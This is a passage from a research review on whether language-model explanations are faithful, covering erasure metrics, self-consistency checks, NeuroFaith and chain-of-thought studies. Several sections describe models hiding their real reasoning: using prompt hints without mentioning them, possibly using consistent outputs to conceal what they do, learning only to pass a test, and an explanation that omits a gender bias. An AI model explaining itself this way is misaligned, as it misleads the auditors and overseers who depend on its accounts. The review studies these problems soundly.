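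Measuring faithfulness takes little compute, but searching for the best explanation may take much more. On the two-fact puzzles, beam search with the smaller model took almost 21 hours on one graphics processor, while the gradient method took two minutes. The researchers could not run beam search on the four datasets with the longest texts. Beam search is also only approximate, and on BoolQ it scored 261.4, below leave-one-out's 323.1.

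### Objections to the design

MaSF can reject the hypothesis that masked texts are in-distribution, but it can never prove that they are. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend repeated checks with different methods, though few such methods exist. They add that ROAR relies on the same assumption without testing it.

That is a fair reply, although they discount the test where its results are unfavorable. On a few datasets, MaSF rejected the fully masked texts even after masked fine-tuning. They blame the test, because its record of normal values contains very little fully masked text, and they point out that the models matched the most-common-class baseline. Their explanation is plausible, but a model could also fall back on the most common class because the input was unfamiliar, so matching the baseline doesn't show that the test was wrong.

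The paper also has no direct evidence for its claim that masked fine-tuning makes explanations more faithful. The obvious experiment would score the same importance measures on an ordinary model, but the metric is invalid there. Madsen and colleagues instead argue that methods which mask tokens have a sound basis only in a model that supports masking. They also cite the comparison with Recursive ROAR, and earlier work on images that found gradient methods behaved better on robust models. These points make the claim likely for methods like leave-one-out and give it weaker support for gradient methods. The scores on the masked fine-tuned model do not depend on this claim.

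A company that already has a hiring model would have to retrain it. Madsen and colleagues call this a significant limitation, but reply that the law increasingly requires developers to think about explanation before deployment, citing the European Union's "right to explanation". Retraining does not take very long at this scale, since the smaller model took under seven hours on the slowest dataset. But retraining would not help an applicant whom the old model had rejected, because the new model may reach its decisions differently.

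The use of beam search raises a further objection, though this is an inference from the design and not a published finding. An explanation optimised on a metric will score well on it, so the 187.3 shows that the search worked but is not independent evidence of faithfulness. This is harmless only if one accepts erasure as the definition of importance, so that the most important words are those whose removal does the most damage, which are the words the search looks for.

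That definition can differ from what people want to know. Suppose a review calls a film "not bad" and the model classifies it as positive. Masking "not" would flip the prediction, while masking "bad" might change little, so "bad" would rank low even if the model had used the two words together. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that perturbation, retraining and randomisation tests each capture something different, and that none covers all of faithfulness. A developer who optimises explanations by erasure would therefore benefit from checking them with a test they did not optimise for, such as planted shortcuts.

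One can also test the metric itself. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a copy of a model on randomly masked inputs and never mask more during the test than during training. They added increasing amounts of noise to reasonable explanations and checked whether several metrics ranked the noisier ones lower. On a scale from −1 (a perfect ranking) to 1 (exactly backwards), ordinary erasure scored 0.81, ROAR 0.99 and F-Fidelity −0.60 for one explanation method on small photographs. This supports random masking as a remedy, at least for images. On short film reviews, however, ordinary erasure ranked the explanations correctly without special training. The test was easy because the noise rose in steps of 20%, but the result leaves open how much masked fine-tuning matters for text.

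### Generative models

Madsen and colleagues concede that their method does not carry over immediately from RoBERTa, a classifier, to chatbots, which write text one token at a time and do not normally learn a mask token. They suggest masking random input tokens in a further round of training, or telling an instruction-tuned model that parts of the text are redacted. Vafa and colleagues had already applied a similar idea to GPT-2, an early generative model, for a different kind of explanation.

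In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) change the replacement text instead of the model. They mask the 10% of tokens that an importance measure ranks highest, and a second language model fills the gaps with fluent text meant to change the prediction. If the prediction stays the same, they mask another 10%, up to half the text. They should need to replace fewer tokens when the importance measure is better.

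They tested this on Gemma-2b, a small open model. For its instruction-tuned version, between 93% and 99% of the masked film reviews were out-of-distribution by their measure, compared with 1% to 11% of the rewritten ones. For a version fine-tuned on the task, masking caused almost no problem, even though its training included no masking. The need for masked fine-tuning may therefore vary between models. The rewriting method needs no change to the deployed model, but the second model adds words as well as removing them, so a prediction may flip because of the added words.

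*CASE* (2026) gives a further reason for caution about masking in generative models. Researchers masked part of the question so that Llama-3.1-8B, another open model, would rely more on its chain-of-thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Masking 60% to 80% of the question worked best. Masking all of it lowered accuracy because the model could no longer see the claim it had to judge.

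*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tests erasure on two models, one known to be more faithful to its written reasoning than the other. Erasing that reasoning should have changed the more faithful model's answers more, but it changed them less. If the same can happen with input tokens, training a generative model to accept masks would make the erasure metric valid to run but would not make its score a reliable measure of faithfulness.

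## Can the explanations that language models give of themselves be tested?

Chatbots will explain their answers when asked, but the tests for importance measures don't transfer easily to these self-explanations, because many companies let outsiders query a model but not inspect or retrain it, and because free-form reasons are harder to test than a ranking of words. In the 2024 self-explanation study, Madsen and colleagues therefore ask the model for explanations that imply something about its behaviour. They then run the model again to see whether it behaves that way, which they call a self-consistency check.

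### Running the model again

The checks cover three kinds of explanation:

- For a counterfactual explanation, the model edits the input so that it would give the opposite answer. The edited text should then produce that answer.
- For a feature-attribution explanation, the model lists the words it needed. Once the researchers mask those words, it should no longer be able to answer.
- For a redaction explanation, the model masks the words itself, and should again be unable to answer.

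In one example, the open model Llama2 judged a candidate unsuitable for a senior software job. The researchers asked it for an edit of at most five words that would change its answer, and the model replaced a bachelor's degree in biology with one in computer science. It said "yes" to the edited résumé, so the explanation passed the test.

The researchers submit the edited text in a new chat session because the original session contains the request for a résumé that deserved a "yes", which alone might lead the model to answer "yes".

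For the other two checks, the model needs a way to say that it cannot answer. Huang and colleagues had earlier asked ChatGPT for numerical confidence scores, but the scores were poorly calibrated, and ChatGPT tended not to choose between "positive" and "negative" when information was missing. Madsen and colleagues made use of this tendency by telling the model that the text may contain redacted words and offering "unknown" as an answer. A feature-attribution or redaction explanation passes if the model answers "unknown".

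The researchers count only examples that the model classified correctly at first. Otherwise, a model that mistook a positive review for a negative one could be asked for a negative version, return the review unchanged, and still pass.

The study tested Llama2 (7 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon (7 and 40 billion) and Mistral (7 billion), which were current in 2023. The tasks were film reviews (IMDB), two sets of multiple-choice questions about short texts (bAbI-1 and MCTest), and judging whether one text follows from another (RTE). On film reviews, the most faithful explanations were counterfactuals for Llama2, feature attributions for Mistral and redactions for Falcon 40B. The larger Llama2 gave faithful counterfactuals only on film reviews, but faithful feature attributions only on RTE and bAbI-1. Rewording the prompts made little difference. Madsen and colleagues concluded that self-explanations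 should not be trusted in general, because their faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the type of explanation.

They acknowledge that a failed check is weaker evidence than a passed one, because a different prompt might have worked. The "unknown" checks are also strict. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a language model may still predict a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word is removed, because it falls back on prior knowledge. This may mean that the listed words were not the real basis for the answer. But a model that always guesses would fail whatever words it listed, so these checks partly measure how readily a model answers "unknown".

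Newer models do better on the counterfactual check. In the 2026 study by Kalyvas and colleagues, which used the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, each doubling in model size was associated with a 12-percentage-point increase in how often a model's edits changed its own prediction. The edits mostly stayed close to the original text, so the larger models were not passing by rewriting everything. Some of the poor results from 2024 therefore probably reflect weak models rather than a permanent limit. Kalyvas and colleagues still warn against treating these counterfactuals as direct access to a model's internal reasoning.

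### What does passing the check prove?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that these tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model might produce its answers and explanations through different internal processes whose results happen to agree. It might even have learned to use consistent outputs to hide what it is doing.

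Parcalabescu and Frank ran several existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, and the tests gave different results. They also proposed their own measure, CC-SHAP, which uses SHAP to score how much each input token contributed to the answer and how much to the explanation, and then compares the two sets of scores. This comes closer to the model's workings than comparing outputs does, but they say that CC-SHAP, like the existing tests, measures only self-consistency.

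Madsen and colleagues, by contrast, hold that a counterfactual is faithful if it changes the prediction as requested. Whether this is right depends on what the explanation claims. If it claims only that a computer-science degree would have changed the answer, the check is enough to verify it without any ground truth. But a recruiter will probably take it to mean that the biology degree was the reason for the rejection, and the check can't establish that. The model might have marked the applicant down for "women's chess club", and the computer-science degree might only have made up the difference. The explanation would then pass the check without revealing the bias. Since Chandar and co-authors define faithfulness by the process behind an output, Parcalabescu and Frank seem to have the stronger argument.

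### Looking inside the model

Chandar's next paper on the subject accepts much of the objection. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, compare what a model writes with what happens inside it. The first version appeared in June 2025, and the machine-learning conference ICML lists *NeuroFaith* for 2026. The method has three steps:

1. A second language model reads the explanation and extracts the concepts it cites.
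2. An interpretability tool tests whether each concept is present in the relevant part of the network, or whether it affects the answer.
3. The score is the share of concepts that pass.

In symbols:

F(x, e) = (1/p) Σᵢ 1[I_Γ(cᵢ) > 0]

Here e is the explanation of the model's answer to input x, and it cites p concepts, c₁ to c_p. Γ is the part of the network being examined (a "circuit"), and I_Γ(cᵢ) is the tool's score for a concept. The bracket is 1 if that score is positive and 0 otherwise. One explanation of how a model classified a contract clause cited three concepts, two of which had positive scores, so the explanation scored 0.67.

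The main experiment uses two-step questions, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. The model has to get from *Persona* to Ingmar Bergman, and then to Sweden. If it answers "Sweden" and explains that Bergman directed the film, the concept to look for is "Ingmar Bergman".

To look for it, the researchers use a tool called Patchscopes. They take the model's internal state at the word "Persona" from several early-to-middle layers, insert it into a new prompt that asks "What is the following?", and let the model describe it. If Bergman's name appears in any of the descriptions, the explanation counts as faithful. With only one concept to find, each explanation scores either 0 or 1. These are the results on a dataset built from Wikidata, in per cent:

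| Model | Questions answered correctly | Faithful, correct answers | Faithful, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.1 | 48.4 | 57.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.6 | 60.8 | 55.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 22.3 | 68.8 | 60.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 21.2 | 51.1 | 32.6 |

Larger Gemma models explain their correct answers more faithfully than smaller ones do. Bhan and colleagues also conclude that explanations tend to be more faithful when the answer is correct, although the reverse is true of the smallest model. On Socrates, a harder set of questions, the largest model's explanations were faithful for only 27.3% of correct answers and 7.6% of wrong ones.

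Tests of a model's outputs can miss explanations that don't match its internal states. In one case, a model correctly named William Chomsky as the father of Carol Chomsky's spouse, but explained that the spouse was Morris Halle. Its decoded internal states referred to Noam Chomsky, the correct spouse. The explanation would have passed a common behavioural test that adds words such as "the spouse of" to a question and checks whether the explanation mentions them.

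### Classification, detection and steering

For classification, Bhan and colleagues test whether a concept affects the answer. They average the model's internal states over texts that contain the concept and over texts that do not, and take the difference as the concept's direction. They then subtract this direction in growing amounts and fit a straight line to the probability of the predicted class. The slope is the concept's score. (Removing a useful concept should lower the probability and give a negative slope, whereas the formula counts positive scores. This is presumably a slip in the notation.)

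Larger Gemma-2 models did not consistently score higher. On correctly classified news articles, the average score was 54.6% for the 2B model, 96.0% for the 9B model and 74.0% for the 27B model. On contract clauses, all three scored between 53% and 59%, while Mistral reached 94.8%.

The researchers also trained a linear probe to predict from a model's internal states whether NeuroFaith would classify an explanation as faithful. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, ranged from 61.1% to 74.5%. A probe trained on one task worked moderately well on some other tasks, but only in the largest model.

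They then pushed the model's internal states in the "faithful" direction while it wrote its explanations. This made 8.7% to 11.1% of the unfaithful two-step explanations faithful. Pushing against a direction that other researchers had linked to hallucination worked almost as well. Perhaps steering mainly helps the model name the right fact, which also happens to be the one Patchscopes finds.

### Who checks the tools?

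NeuroFaith comes closer to measuring faithfulness as defined than a self-consistency check does, but it relies on post-hoc tools for reading internal states. This brings back part of the original validation problem, because there is no ground truth for what an internal state means either. If Patchscopes does not find Bergman, the model may have answered without representing Bergman internally, or the tool may have missed the name. Even if Patchscopes finds Bergman, the model may not have used that information. Bhan and colleagues recognise this second problem, and describe the two-step scores as measuring detection and the classification scores as estimating causal influence.

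A Patchscopes description may also include information that the internal state lacks, though this is an inference and not a published finding. The tool runs the state through most of the model again, so a state that represents only "Persona" could yield a description that mentions Bergman because the model looks up the director while writing it.

The authors validate their pipeline in several ways:

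- The model that extracts concepts, Qwen3-32B, found the right one in 99.5% of complete reasoning chains. Replacing it with another model, Phi-4, gave faithfulness scores that correlated at about 90% with the originals.
- Examining a single internal state instead of the full set changed the scores by only about 10%.
- They compared NeuroFaith with two older methods on how well each one's "faithful" explanations located a model's mistakes. NeuroFaith did better than both in six of nine settings.

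The first two checks show that the scores are stable, but stable scores can still be wrong. The third is more informative because it uses the model's behaviour as outside evidence. For example, if a faithful explanation names the wrong director, telling the model the right one should help it. But this comparison covered only 352 examples, and in two of the nine settings the explanations NeuroFaith labelled faithful were worse guides than those it labelled unfaithful. On the full dataset, the explanations labelled faithful were better guides in eight of the nine settings.

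### Written reasoning as explanation

There is a similar debate about chain-of-thought, which comes before the answer and may help produce it. Barez, Wu and colleagues argued in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain-of-thought treated it as a way to interpret models.

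Some of the evidence Barez and colleagues cite comes from experiments in which researchers put a suggested answer in the prompt. Models often adopted the answer without mentioning the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another case, a model calculated the longest side of a triangle as 16 and later used the correct value, 13, without comment, so the written steps could not have been the whole computation. Barez and colleagues want researchers to check written reasoning by intervening on the model's internals, much as NeuroFaith does for classification.

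In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply that hint-based tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. In their hint experiments, the usual test classified at least 80% of the reasoning as unfaithful. They then applied two other tests to the same cases. One of these replaces the reasoning with an ellipsis to see whether the answer changes. For some models, more than half of the supposedly unfaithful reasoning passed one of the two tests. They do not claim that all written reasoning is faithful.

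They also sampled many responses to each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B, but below 50% for the other two models. Most users read only one response, though, and a model that mentioned the hint just 13% of the time would still reach about 89% over 16 responses. When the hint was hidden in metadata, sampling more responses barely raised the chance of a mention.

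The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful explanations is still useful. In the hiring example above, the explanation "A computer-science degree would have changed the answer" can be true but leave out the gender bias. For an auditor, though, that omission would matter as much as a falsehood.

Herrewijnen and colleagues want self-explanations that people can act on, so they suggest treating them as arguments to examine rather than reports of how a model reached its answer. A medical system could present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. Experiments could then measure whether this improves doctors' decisions. This avoids some of the measurement problem, because a doctor can check an argument about a patient without knowing how the model works. But this approach does not help the recruiter, who needs to know why the system rejected someone.

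### Can models learn to explain themselves faithfully?

Madsen and colleagues suggested training a model on one type of explanation and testing it on the others. If training on counterfactuals also improved feature attributions and redactions, that would be some reason to trust free-form explanations, which self-consistency checks can't test.

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) reports a close version of this experiment on Tulu-2, a family of models derived from Llama2. The researchers had no true explanations to train on, so they masked one word at a time (leave-one-out) to find the word that mattered most to each prediction. They used this word to build one-word explanations of all three types. An explanation passed if following it changed the prediction, which is an easier test than requiring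 the model to answer "unknown".

For the 13-billion-parameter model on short social-media posts, training raised the share of explanations that were faithful from 14.0% to 25.5% for feature attributions, from 11.0% to 20.4% for redactions and from 30.3% to 59.5% for counterfactuals. Training on one type of explanation also tended to improve the others. The gains carried over to new tasks consistently only for feature attributions. The scores remained low partly because only 30% to 44% of the training examples passed the check.

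The models might have learned only to pass the test. Doi and colleagues argue against this by pointing to the words the models chose. A model trained on sentiment picked words like "hate" for sentiment but "Iraq" and "Google" for news topics, so it was not following one fixed rule. However, a person guessing which words matter would choose much the same ones, so the model's choices do not show that it had learned anything about itself.

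In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired behaviour. They inserted either a random word or a biasing hint into a question. In one example, they changed "Jordan stayed late at the office" to "Jordan secretly stayed late". They rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion if it had changed the answer, and for leaving it out if it had not.

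Their measure is the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. For hints, the correlation rose from near zero to 0.664 in Llama3.1-8B and 0.607 in Qwen3-8B, and the improvement carried over to new datasets. Transfer between types of insertion was much weaker. Llama reached 0.178 on hints after training only on random words, but training on hints did not carry over to random words, and Qwen showed no such transfer.

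Cheah and colleagues also trained models to say "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models became fairly good at this, but still did not mention the insertion when they explained their answers.

The reinforcement-learning gains may be overstated. Before training, Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions changed the model's answers, and they did not update these records as the model changed. They warn that some of the improvement may come from the model's decisions shifting to match the old records more closely rather than from better disclosure.
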